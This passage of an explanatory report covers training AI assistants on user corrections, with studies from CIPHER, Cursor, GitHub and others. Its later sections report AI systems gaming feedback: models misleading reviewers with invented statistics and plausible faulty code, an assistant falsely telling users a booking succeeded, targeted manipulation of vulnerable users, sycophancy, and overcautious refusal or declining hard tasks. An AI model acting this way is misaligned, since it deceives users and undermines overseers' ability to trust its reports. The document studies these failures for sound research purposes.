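Finally, they can use the correction effort as a negative reward, so the draft's reward is −10. If drafts for similar requests average −6, this one did worse than usual, and reinforcement learning makes it less likely. The reward doesn't indicate which words were wrong.

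The choice of training method matters most when the user corrects only part of the draft. Suppose they fix the day but leave in the small talk they dislike. Imitation teaches the assistant to write small talk, but the comparison doesn't, because the small talk appears in both versions and cancels out. The correction effort is only 1, so the draft scores as nearly perfect. If the user overlooks the wrong day, imitation teaches the assistant to repeat the mistake, and neither the comparison nor the correction effort penalizes it.

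### Earlier ways of learning from edits

*Coactive learning* is the name for learning from users who return a somewhat better answer, which may still be far from the best one. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (2012) gives a simple algorithm for it. The algorithm describes each answer by a list of features and keeps a weight for each feature:

new weights = old weights + features of the user's version − features of the draft

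In the email, the features might be an informal greeting and a line of small talk. The draft has values 0 and 1, and the user's version has 1 and 0. If both weights start at zero, the correction changes them to +1 and −1, so the assistant will favour an informal greeting and no small talk next time. As long as each correction closes at least a fixed fraction of the gap to the best answer, the average shortfall over T rounds has an upper limit proportional to 1/√T, so four times as many rounds halve the limit. *Coactive Critiquing* (2016) points out that this method assumes the system already knows every feature the user cares about. The paper's own method therefore also lets users criticise an example, which can reveal features the system lacked.

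Some translation systems learn in a similar way. They update after each sentence a translator corrects, so a technical term corrected in the first paragraph is more likely to be right in the second.

An assistant built on a large language model can store what it learns in words. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduced a framework called PRELUDE and a method called CIPHER, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. When a user edits a draft substantially, CIPHER prompts the model to describe the preference behind the edit, such as "informal greeting, short, no small talk". For a new request, it retrieves the descriptions from the most similar earlier requests, combines them and adds the result to the prompt. Users can read the description and correct it. Developers also don't have to train a separate model for each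 person, which is expensive and can weaken a model's safety behaviour.

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on 200 summaries and 200 emails, with GPT-4 playing both the assistant and the user. The simulated user wanted a different style for each type of document, and the assistant had to infer each style.

| Total edit distance | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description for all documents, updated after every edit | 57,915 | 26,852 |
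| CIPHER, best version for each task | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| Assistant that knows the true preferences | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by about a third for summaries and 73% for emails, but a large gap remained. Using a single style description for every document produced worse summaries than not learning at all, because a style that suited one type of document made another worse.

### Theory and tests of the three signals

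Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, compared the signals mathematically and then trained models on edits. Their theory compares the assistant with an ideal one, written π*, which has the lowest expected edit cost among assistants that stay reasonably close to the original. The main analysis makes two assumptions about users. One is a "balance equation":

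chance of editing y into y′ ÷ chance of editing y′ into y = π*(y′ | x) ÷ π*(y | x)

If the ideal assistant writes the Friday email nine times as often as the Thursday one, users must be nine times as likely to change Thursday to Friday as Friday to Thursday. The other assumption is that users always have at least a probability γ of turning a draft directly into the best response.

Together, these assumptions guarantee that editing brings responses closer to the ideal:

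distance from the ideal after editing ≤ (1 − γ) × distance before editing

If γ is 0.2, one round of edits leaves at most 80% of the distance. If developers could train the assistant to reproduce the edited responses perfectly, then collect new edits and repeat the process, at most 33% of the original distance would remain after five rounds.

The result is encouraging, but the ideal depends on how much people edit a response. A response with an error that nobody notices gets no edits, so it can count as ideal. The theory therefore covers how fast an assistant learns to produce responses that people leave unedited, which may still contain errors.

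The three signals have different strengths in this analysis:

| Signal | When it works well | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating y′ | Users edit thoroughly, or the first drafts are already good | Some error can remain however many edits the developers collect |
| Preferring y′ to y | The logged pairs cover the kinds of response the trained assistant might give | Poor coverage greatly increases the number of edits needed |
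| Using c as a negative reward | The cost is easy to predict, and the logs include responses like the ideal ones | The method in the proof is impractical to compute |

The cost method first trains a model to predict how much effort it takes to edit any response. For unfamiliar responses, it assumes the highest effort consistent with the logs. Otherwise, the assistant could learn to give strange responses that the model wrongly predicts are easy to edit.

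Misra and colleagues also combined signals in two ways. Joint training adds the imitation loss to the preference loss. Switching trains several assistants separately and then chooses between them during use. For each request, it picks the assistant with the lowest value of:

average cost so far − α × √(log t ÷ times used)

Here t is the number of the current request and α controls how much the method explores. Suppose α is 0.1, and assistant A has an average correction effort of 0.40 after 100 requests while B has 0.45 after four. The values are about 0.38 for A and 0.34 for B. B's value is lower, so it gets the next request even though its average is higher, because four requests are too few to rule it out.

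The experiments used summaries and emails adapted from the CIPHER study. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails. Another language model played the user, either as a thorough editor that applied every preference for the document or as a partial editor that applied only some. The final test always used the thorough editor. The table shows edit distance divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better.

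| Training method | Summaries, thorough editor | Summaries, partial editor | Emails, thorough editor | Emails, partial editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Joint training | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, imitation worked much better for summaries when the training edits were thorough. Preference training depended less on thoroughness for emails, but with the thorough editor it produced worse summaries than no training did. Joint training reduced the editing of summaries by up to 78% but did not reduce the editing of emails by the partial editor. Switching was never the best method, but its average was always within about 0.08 of the best method's. These trends held when a different language model played the user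 in the test.

Models trained on preferences, alone or jointly, tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit. The researchers cut off the repetition before measuring, so the results don't include the effort of deleting it. The paper has a theorem about using correction effort as a reward, the most direct way to train on it, but the researchers didn't test this because it was hard to implement.

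### Rewards for suggestions in a code editor

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has trained a model on simpler feedback. Its Tab feature suggests the programmer's next change, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a September 2025 company post by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how a reward can teach the model when to make a suggestion. The table shows their example beside the action-item times from earlier sections, which are given as seconds saved compared with withholding the item.

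| What happens | Cursor's example reward | Seconds saved on an action item |
|---|---|---|
| The user accepts the suggestion | 0.75 | 15.7 |
| The user rejects it | −0.25 | −4.9 |
| The assistant shows nothing | 0 | 0 |

If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is above zero only if p is more than 0.25, so a model that maximises the reward shows a suggestion only above that probability. The show threshold for action items was almost the same, at 0.24. The 25% in Cursor's post is an illustration. A developer who has measured how long reading, deleting and adding take could use those times as the reward, and they would determine the threshold. This again assumes that users notice every error.

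Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and accounts for a suggestion's length. During training, the model varies its suggestions, and the training program makes those that earned high rewards more likely. The method needs feedback on the current version of the model, because feedback on an old version applies to suggestions the new one may no longer make. Cursor therefore released new versions throughout the day and took 1.5 to 2 hours to collect data for each step. Few companies have enough traffic to do this. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day.

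The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% larger share of them. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), but programmers benefited from having fewer unwanted suggestions to read.

GitHub's figures for Copilot's next edit suggestions, a similar feature that proposes changes to existing code, follow the same pattern. GitHub compared each new model in 2025 with the one then in use. The last column is based on the assumption that the acceptance rate is the share of shown suggestions that users accept.

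| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

The May and November models interrupted programmers less while making about the same number of useful suggestions. However, none of these figures counts suggestions that would have helped but that the model withheld. In those cases, the programmer writes the code by hand, and the log contains no suggestion to correct.

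### Counting the code that stays

Programmers may rewrite or delete code after accepting it, so correction effort can continue after acceptance. GitHub's *The road to better completions*, a company post from October 2025, explains that Copilot's developers originally aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate. They found that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. They now also count the accepted characters that remain in the code, and a new model raised that count by 20%.

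Suppose two models each make ten code suggestions. Users accept six of the first model's suggestions and keep all 20 characters of each. They accept four of the second model's and keep 70 characters of each. The first model has the higher acceptance rate, 60% against 40%, but users keep only 120 characters of its code, compared with 280 of the second model's.

In an early study of Copilot, Ziegler and colleagues found that acceptance rate matched developers' own sense of productivity better than measures of how long the code lasted. This is weak evidence for using acceptance rate as a reward, because developers in METR's trial felt faster while working more slowly.

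Cursor later applied live training to Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (a post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company collects users' reactions to the current model, converts them into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases it. In a comparison run on live users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The post gives no margins of error for these small changes.

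People may also keep code because they haven't noticed what is wrong with it. Both companies have had to change their rewards after models learned to exploit them, a problem covered in the next section.

Finished work can also be a poor example to imitate. GitHub first trained its next-edit model on pull requests, which are sets of finished changes that developers submit for review. The model too often suggested nothing. Pull requests omit the order of the changes, abandoned attempts and most moments when the right choice was to leave the code alone. GitHub got better results from a smaller, carefully selected set of recordings of volunteers editing code. An assistant for action items would likewise learn more from a log of the user's changes than from the list they finally sent.

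### When users edit little or nothing

Most people don't edit every draft. In one of the hospital trials described earlier, clinicians used 20% of the AI-drafted replies, so most drafts left developers with no edit to learn from. People who do edit may be unusually careful or have unusually difficult work.

A user's lack of response is hard to interpret. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open imitation of Cursor's method that records a rejection if the user edits something else or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A programmer who spends 12 seconds checking a good suggestion therefore counts as having rejected it. For drafted documents, developers usually assume the opposite and treat an unchanged draft as a success.

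In an invented example, users send 1,000 lists of action items drafted by an assistant, 850 of them unchanged. They check 600 of the unchanged lists and find nothing wrong. They send the other 250 without reading them, and 100 of those contain errors. If developers use all 850 as good examples, about 12% of the examples contain errors. If developers drop the unchanged lists, the assistant learns only from meetings where its draft needed correcting, and it may start changing things that were right. GitHub added examples in which the correct action was to make no edit, partly for this reason.

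Reading time and transcript use help distinguish lists that people checked from lists they didn't read. Developers can also pay someone to review some of the responses, but they then have to choose which ones.

### Choosing what to send to an editor

Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions*, looked for a way to find responses that need editing without paying for a review of every one. The editor can be a human expert or a stronger AI system, and either confirms a response or changes it. Mirrokni and colleagues proved that the best policy, given a limited budget and a limit on the share of reviews that end in confirmation, has this form:

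send the response to the editor if the chance of an edit > α + β × cost of the review

The constant α rises when too many reviews end in confirmation, and β rises when the budget is tight. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.05 per minute, a two-minute review is worthwhile when the chance of an edit is above 30%, and a ten-minute review when it is above 70%. The show threshold weighs probability against effort in the same way.

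In practice nobody knows the true chance of an edit, so the program, EDIT, estimates it. A small language model converts each question and response into numbers, and a simple formula turns these into a probability. The formula improves with each review. After each batch, EDIT also adjusts α to keep the share of confirmations near a chosen limit. EDIT never exceeds the budget. Over 250 batches with the experiment's settings, the average share of confirmations can exceed the limit by at most 4.4 percentage points.

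The researchers tested EDIT on Llama 3.3 70B's answers to questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. EDIT could send the editor up to five answers from each batch of ten. For comparison, the researchers asked Llama to pick the answers that needed correction, and also tried random scores.

| Test | Errors found by EDIT | Errors found by Llama | Reviews that led to an edit: EDIT / Llama / random |
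|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 78% | 62% | 47% / 44% / 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | 70% | 24% | 66% / 47% / 47% |
| PopQA | 41% | 22% | 75% / 75% / 57% |
| GPQA | 64% | 31% | 59% / 45% / 46% |

EDIT found more errors than Llama partly because it used more of the budget. Judging from the figures, it sent about 1,250 MMLU-Pro answers to the editor, while Llama sent about 600. On PopQA, a test of obscure facts, the extra reviews explain the whole difference in errors found, since reviews led to an edit equally often for both. On MMLU-Pro and GPQA, EDIT was also better at choosing which answers to send, while Llama was no better than chance at picking out its own mistakes.

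In the main experiment, the tests' answer keys determined which answers needed an edit, and no editor corrected anything. A person who checked 200 examples agreed with the keys 96.5% of the time. The researchers didn't train a model on the corrections, so it is unknown how much those corrections would improve an assistant.

EDIT also learns only from the responses it sends for review. If it wrongly gives one type of error a low score, it may never receive enough examples to correct the score. Similarly, if an editor overlooks an error and records a confirmation, EDIT learns to skip such responses. Sending a small random sample to careful reviewers would help with both problems. An AI editor may overlook omissions in particular, as many AI judges do.

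### One person's taste

Many edits reflect one person's preferences. GitHub found that some developers wanted its model to suggest edits immediately and constantly, while others thought it too eager. A model trained on everyone's reactions will end up somewhere in between and may suit neither group. GitHub is exploring a version that adapts to each developer.

The same person can also want different things in different situations, as the CIPHER experiment assumed. Someone who removes small talk from emails to a colleague may want to keep it in emails to a client.

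Developers can reduce the problem by treating preferences and factual corrections differently. They can record one user's preference for short emails in a description that applies only to that user, who can read and change it. The assistant could mishear a deadline for anyone, so a correction of that mistake is more suitable for training the shared model. It is often unclear whether an edit reflects a preference or corrects a fact, but comparing independent edits by several people can help, as described earlier.

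### Errors early in a long task

A correction is harder to trace to its cause in an hour-long task than in a short email, because the agent may make the mistake long before it writes the sentence the user corrects. Suppose an agent transcribes a meeting, checks the team's calendar and writes a list of action items, and the user changes "Tuesday" to "Thursday". The agent may have mistranscribed the recording, read an old calendar entry or copied the date incorrectly. Each mistake needs a different improvement, but the edit doesn't show which one the agent made.

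Giving one reward for the whole task doesn't solve this. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, a post from May 2026, explains that a single run can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. One faulty step among hundreds then has little effect on the final reward. Cursor's remedy is to give feedback at the faulty step:

1. Find the message in which the model went wrong.
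2. Insert a short hint just before it. If the model tried to use a tool that doesn't exist, the hint lists the available tools.
3. Record how the hint changes the probabilities of what the model writes next.
4. Train the model to produce those probabilities without the hint, for that message only.

For the wrong deadline, a hint could point to the moment in the recording when the team moved the date. But somebody first has to discover that the error came from the transcript. Unlike a call to a missing tool, a misheard date doesn't produce an error message that marks the faulty step. Cursor used the method for several kinds of behaviour, including coding style and communication, but the post doesn't report how much it contributed to the final model.

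Longer tasks also give developers less frequent feedback. Jackson and colleagues expect users to respond to agents only every few hours, but they think each reaction will be more informative because the user judges a complete result. A complete result takes longer to check, though, so users may be less likely to find everything wrong with it.

### Simulated editors

Language models played the users in the main CIPHER experiments and in all the tests by Misra and colleagues. Simulated users make experiments cheap and repeatable, but they can behave quite differently from people. When Gao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to edit drafts, it always changed something, even if the draft already matched the preferences. They had to add a step in which GPT-4 first decided whether the draft needed editing. Without that step, the measured correction effort would have been high even for a perfect assistant.

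The simulated editors also knew exactly which styles to apply, didn't get tired or bored, and weren't looking for mistakes such as a wrong deadline or a missing promise. The experiments therefore show how well an assistant can learn a consistent style from consistent edits. They are much weaker evidence about whether it can learn to avoid factual errors, which users have to notice before they can correct them.

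Gao and colleagues ran a small test in which three people edited a mixture of drafts from CIPHER and from an assistant that knew the preferences. The total edit distance averaged 211 for CIPHER and 98 for the other assistant. Participants left 60% of CIPHER's drafts unchanged, compared with 77% of the other assistant's. The ranking matched the simulation, but the participants were following preferences the researchers had given them, not their own.

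Image editing has a similar problem. Some tools outline an object after the user clicks on it, and developers often test them with a program that chooses where to click. *RClicks* (2024) compared such programs' clicks with more realistic ones and found that these tests can make the tools look better than they are in real use.

Cursor trained on live feedback partly because a person is much harder to simulate than the computer they are using. Developers without millions of users can at least check a simulated editor by having people edit a few hundred of the same drafts. They can then compare how often people and the simulated editor make changes, how much they change, and which planted errors they catch. If the simulated editor catches 95% of missing items and people catch 40%, a model trained with the simulated editor will be penalized for omissions that real users would not correct, and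 the amount of editing the simulated editor does will not predict how much real users do.

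## How the measure is gamed and what limits the damage

Measured effort can fall for reasons that have nothing to do with better drafts. Leaving reading time aside, the effort a log records is:

fixing effort = errors × share noticed × share of those fixed × time per fix

Suppose 100 lists of action items contain 200 errors. Users notice 60% of them, fix 90% of the ones they notice, and spend 10 seconds on each fix.

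| Change | Fixing effort | Errors left in the lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 min | 92 |
| The assistant makes half as many errors | 9 min | 46 |
| Users notice half as large a share | 9 min | 146 |
| Users fix half as large a share of what they notice | 9 min | 146 |

All three changes halve the effort, but only the first is an improvement.

Selection alone can cause this, even if the assistant doesn't intend it. Suppose 1,000 drafts each contain one error. Half of the errors are obvious, and users catch 80% of those, while the other half look plausible, and users catch only 20%. Users leave 500 drafts unedited, and 400 of those contain a plausible error. If developers train the assistant to imitate the unedited drafts, 80% of its errors will be plausible, up from 50%. After a second round, the share is 94%. Users then catch only 24% of all errors, compared with 50% at the start, so fixing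 effort has fallen by more than half although every draft still contains an error.

### Eight routes to a lower number

| What lowers measured effort | Sign in the data | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible wording hides errors | Users catch fewer planted errors in the same checking time | On a sample, reviewers do the task before they see the output |
| The assistant leaves out doubtful items | Lists get shorter and recall falls | Search the source for missing items |
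| Output is short, vague or overcautious | Fewer names and dates per item, more refusals | Score required details and check coverage by category |
| The assistant takes only easy tasks | It declines or hands back more tasks | Count every task users sent |
| A small edit conceals a large fault | The same output needs another correction later | Rate how serious faults are, whatever the size of the edit |
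| Output is too long to check | Users catch fewer errors towards the end | Limit length and plant errors in different positions |
| Users lower their standards | They accept test drafts they used to correct | Use a written standard and judges who don't know the source |
| Someone else does the repair | The sender's time falls and the recipients' time rises | Follow a sample of outputs to the last recipient |

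These signs are reasons to check the outputs themselves, but they are not proof. Lists also get shorter when meetings are shorter, and users may catch fewer planted errors because they are tired.

### Errors that look right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval makes errors harder for people to catch. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers usually train the assistant to score well on a reward model, which predicts which answers people will approve of.

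In one task, a small language model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program. A pilot study had shown that reviewers judged programs mostly by running a few simple tests, so the model was rewarded when its program passed the two easiest tests. The researchers then gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to judge each answer and 10 students ten minutes to judge each program. The reviewers earned more money for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

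| Task | Wrong verdicts, before → after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, reviewers' approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The trained model supported wrong answers with invented statistics and selective quotations. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the reviewers wrote. Reviewers spent slightly longer checking the trained model's programs (558 seconds, against 540 before training), so no one could have told from checking time that they were missing more errors.

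In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the original paper's code. They found that the software had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passages at all, so training could reward persuasive arguments but not correct ones. When the researchers supplied the full passages and used a newer model, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the conflict between reward and accuracy disappeared. The software had also cut off about a third of the programming prompts.

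Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately, because real reviewers can't read everything either. The critics didn't repeat the human tests, and they accept that optimising for feedback can reward a model for misleading people. The original results show that outputs from models trained in this way fooled real reviewers, but they are weak evidence that ordinary training has such a large effect. The disputed setup resembles one common situation, in which a user who missed the meeting and doesn't open the transcript can judge a list only by how convincing it looks.

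More recent experiments use AI judges. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a model answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers without an answer key, and train on the answers it had accepted. Its acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy, measured against a hidden answer key, stayed at about 20%. Using a panel of three judges from different model families didn't solve the problem. After training, all three accepted 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44%. A similar gap appeared without training when Zhou picked the judge's favourite from several answers.

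Accuracy was so low because Zhou had stopped the model from writing out its reasoning. When the model could reason, it was right 76% to 88% of the time, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only 9 to 13 percentage points. The gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so a very accurate assistant has less room to game the measure in this way.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) gives an example of such an error. Three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The model worked out each number correctly but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the judge accepted the answer.

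To fix this, Zhou made the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it had to assess. This cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72% to about 1%. A person checking action items could likewise list the promises in the transcript before opening the assistant's list. That takes about as long as doing the task from scratch, so it suits an occasional audit better than everyday use. It also works only if the reviewer can do the task well.

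### Faults outside the user's view

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses feedback from people who see only part of what an assistant did. In one example, an assistant installs software and the user reads the log. If an installation fails, the assistant can leave the error message in the log or suppress it. A user who sees no message can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried the installation.

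Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user loses 5 points from a visible failure, 6 from a hidden one because it takes longer to discover, and none if the assistant doesn't try. A silent log could mean that the assistant hid a failure or that it didn't try. A user who finds these equally likely expects to lose 3 points, so they prefer the silent log to one with an error message. Hiding the failure gets the better rating unless the user thinks the chance of a hidden failure is above five in six.

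Lang and colleagues proved that when such feedback leads training away from the best assistant, the result has at least one of two faults:

- **Deceptive inflation:** people overestimate the assistant's results more than they would with the best assistant, and it gets a better score.
- **Overjustification:** the assistant avoids being underestimated, but at a cost that makes it worse overall, for example by filling the log with details the user doesn't want.

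The proof assumes unlimited feedback, and that the same events always look the same to the user.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports deceptive inflation in simulations. The researchers trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the assistant tried to book a trip with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see. Users gave bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

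One possible fix is to model what the person believed when they gave feedback. In the small examples that Lang and colleagues tested, this led to the best behaviour in three cases out of four, though they attributed one of the three to luck. The method also requires knowing people's beliefs, which is hard outside a toy example. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes a simpler version for some cases, in which the reward model is given only what the person saw. Suppose a user approves a list with a wrong deadline without opening the transcript. A reward model given the transcript as well would learn that people don't mind when a deadline contradicts it. A reward model given only the list can't learn that, though it still can't detect that the deadline is wrong.

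Software can also help users check the assistant's work. The booking system itself should display the confirmation, so that users don't have to rely on the assistant's account. Each action item can link to the passage it came from, which makes wrong items quicker to check but doesn't help with missing ones. The software should copy that passage directly from the transcript, because a model may invent a quotation or leave out the next sentence, in which someone withdraws the promise.

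### Leaving out whatever could be wrong

In the earlier example, counting only measured effort raises the show threshold from 0.24 to 0.69, so the assistant silently drops many items that are probably right. An assistant can also reduce measured effort by writing vaguely. "Priya will send Marta the revised budget by Friday" can be wrong about the sender, the recipient, the document or the day. "Follow up on the budget" gives the user much less to correct, but also much less to act on. Counting each missing name or date as an error removes the advantage of vagueness, though it wrongly penalizes items for promises that have no deadline.

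A model can become overcautious on one kind of question while its other answers look normal. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 point if an AI judge accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. The 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states that one model had answered correctly. A strict judge rejected 11 of those correct answers. After training, the model refused to name 98% of the former capitals it knew when asked questions it hadn't trained on, including Rome for the Roman Empire. It still named the capitals of present-day countries.

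When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the model got 94% of the refused capitals right, so it hadn't forgotten the answers. Its overall accuracy and refusal rate didn't reveal the problem, because they were similar to those of models trained with equally strict but random rejections. In one test, changing only the verdicts on the 12 training answers raised the refusal rate for former capitals from 5% to 90%.

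Users' corrections could have the same effect on action items. If a few users delete correct but casually worded promises, the assistant might stop listing casual promises altogether. If these make up 2% of all items, losing every one lowers overall recall by only 2 percentage points, so developers need to measure recall for each kind of promise. This requires a larger sample, since a random sample of 500 items would contain only about ten casual promises. Developers also have to think of the right categories in advance.

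An assistant can also lower its average correction time by declining hard tasks. Suppose 80 easy tasks each need 10 minutes of correction and 20 hard ones each need 40, for an average of 16. If the assistant declines the hard tasks, the average for the rest falls to 10 minutes. But if people need an hour to do each declined task, their total work rises from 1,600 minutes to 2,000.

Cursor ran into this problem while training Composer. The agent learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalize it for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the agent was making far fewer edits and changed the reward.

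### Long drafts and small edits

If users skim the end of a long list, the average time per item falls even when the later items are worse. Planted errors can reveal the skimming if they are spread through the list in a similar way to the assistant's real errors.

Length can also raise a reward directly. When GitHub rewarded completions that left more code in place, early versions of its model padded their suggestions with comments. GitHub added limits on comments to stop this. Such limits have a drawback, because some code needs a long explanation.

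Small edits can also hide large faults. Suppose an assistant drafts a budget report from last year's spreadsheet, and the user notices one wrong total and corrects it in ten seconds. The edit distance is tiny, but every other number in the report is still out of date. Auditors should therefore rate how serious the original fault was and check whether the edit removed its cause. This takes judgement, and auditors will sometimes disagree.

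### Persuading users to accept less

Measured effort also falls if users come to expect less from the assistant or give up on the task. To stop their booking assistant from lying, Williams and colleagues used another AI model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. The assistant stopped lying but began to discourage people from booking at all, which would leave them with no booking to correct. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

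The assistant can also treat some users differently from others. In simulated therapy conversations where only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to identify those users and give it to them, while it behaved well with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original. The users were simulated and the researchers call parts of their setup unrealistic, so the experiment shows that training can produce this behaviour but not how often it happens in real products.

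A milder problem reached users in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began to withdraw it three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. The Decoder reports that the usual evaluations and small user tests did not reveal the problem, although some experts had concerns about the model's style. OpenAI had no test for excessive agreeableness.

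*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how sycophancy can arise without any intent. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, a reward model can learn to score agreement highly, and further training strengthens the tendency. Correction effort has the same weakness. Suppose a user believes the deadline is Friday when the team agreed on Thursday. The user will change Thursday to Friday but leave Friday alone, so the assistant scores better by writing the wrong date.

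Asking the assistant for points both for and against its answer may help. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged AI answers, half of which were wrong. They trusted wrong answers especially often when the explanation argued only for the answer, and least often when it gave points for and against. However, such explanations give users more to read.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tests a different fix. The model is trained with a label for how strict each evaluator is, so developers can give it the label for a strict evaluator when they want its best work. On average, its rate of agreement with false statements fell from 47.9% to 21.6%, but three of the nine training runs didn't learn the intended behaviour.

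### Workslop

Sometimes the user sends the draft on without fixing it, and someone else has to repair it. Researchers from Stanford and the coaching company BetterUp call such material "workslop", which "appears polished but lacks real substance" (Axios, *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reports that 40% of the 1,150 full-time US employees the researchers surveyed had received some in the past month. Just under half of it passed between colleagues at the same level.

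Respondents said they spent nearly two hours dealing with each piece, but a BetterUp researcher told AB magazine that this was only about 20 minutes more than if the sender hadn't used AI. The figures are people's own estimates from an online survey, and BetterUp sells a platform that it presents as a solution. The survey is better evidence that the problem is common than of how much time people lose to it.

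Respondents in other surveys made similar complaints. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9%) described AI moving work to the recipient. One objected to documents labelled "please verify for accuracy", which felt like subcontracting the check to the reader. Of the software reviewers surveyed for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 60.7% considered low-effort, AI-generated submissions from newcomers at least a minor issue, including 25.9% who considered them a major problem.

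Suppose an assistant saves the sender of a report 30 minutes, but each of three recipients spends 12 extra minutes working out what it means. The sender's log shows a large saving, while the company loses 6 minutes. *Queue & AI* (2026) argues from a mathematical model of workflows that average savings per task can overstate an organisation's gain when rework has only moved to later steps, so studies should include that rework. Tracking every document would be expensive and intrusive, but a company could ask the recipients of a small random sample how long they spent fixing problems.

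### How editors and vendors influence the figures

Editors respond to how a company pays them. An editor paid $30 for a 1,000-word draft earns $30 an hour if a careful edit takes an hour, but $60 an hour if a quick edit takes half as long. The quick edit also makes the assistant look better. Hourly pay has the opposite effect, because an editor earns more by working slowly or leaving the document open. If managers rank editors by speed, even those paid by the hour have a reason to rush and miss errors.

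Low pay makes this worse. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) argues that clients treat both post-editing and the repair of AI-written code as lower-effort work and pay less for it. Yet finding a plausible-looking bug can take more experience than writing the function from scratch.

A company can pay editors by the hour, with a bonus for catching planted errors, and should keep the logs out of staff appraisals. A bonus can discourage carelessness, but it doesn't help people find errors they aren't able to recognize. Reviewers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues earned $3 for a correct verdict on an answer and $1.50 for a wrong one, yet they still accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained. Editors who learn what planted errors look like may also start hunting for those and neglect other errors.

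Vendors can improve their figures without changing the product. In the earlier comparison of assistants for meeting minutes, the vendor of assistant B could truthfully report any of three savings. Assistant B saves 42.5% compared with writing by hand if the vendor counts only the drafts people kept, 20% if it counts every attempt, and 7% compared with assistant A. A buyer should therefore choose the baseline, the tasks and how to count failed drafts before the trial starts.

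### Lower measured effort at a higher full cost

This invented example compares an assistant before and after training on measured effort. Both versions process the same 100 meetings, which contain 900 promises. As before, reading an item takes 3.6 seconds, deleting one takes 1.3 and adding one takes 19.3. Each unnoticed error does 60 seconds of harm.

| For 100 lists | Before training | After training |
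|---|---|---|
| Items shown | 960 | 810 |
| Wrong items | 120 | 40 |
| Share of wrong items noticed | 90% | 50% |
| Missing items | 60 | 130 |
| Share of missing items noticed | 50% | 20% |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Measured effort | 69.6 min | 57.4 min |
| Errors nobody notices | 42 | 124 |
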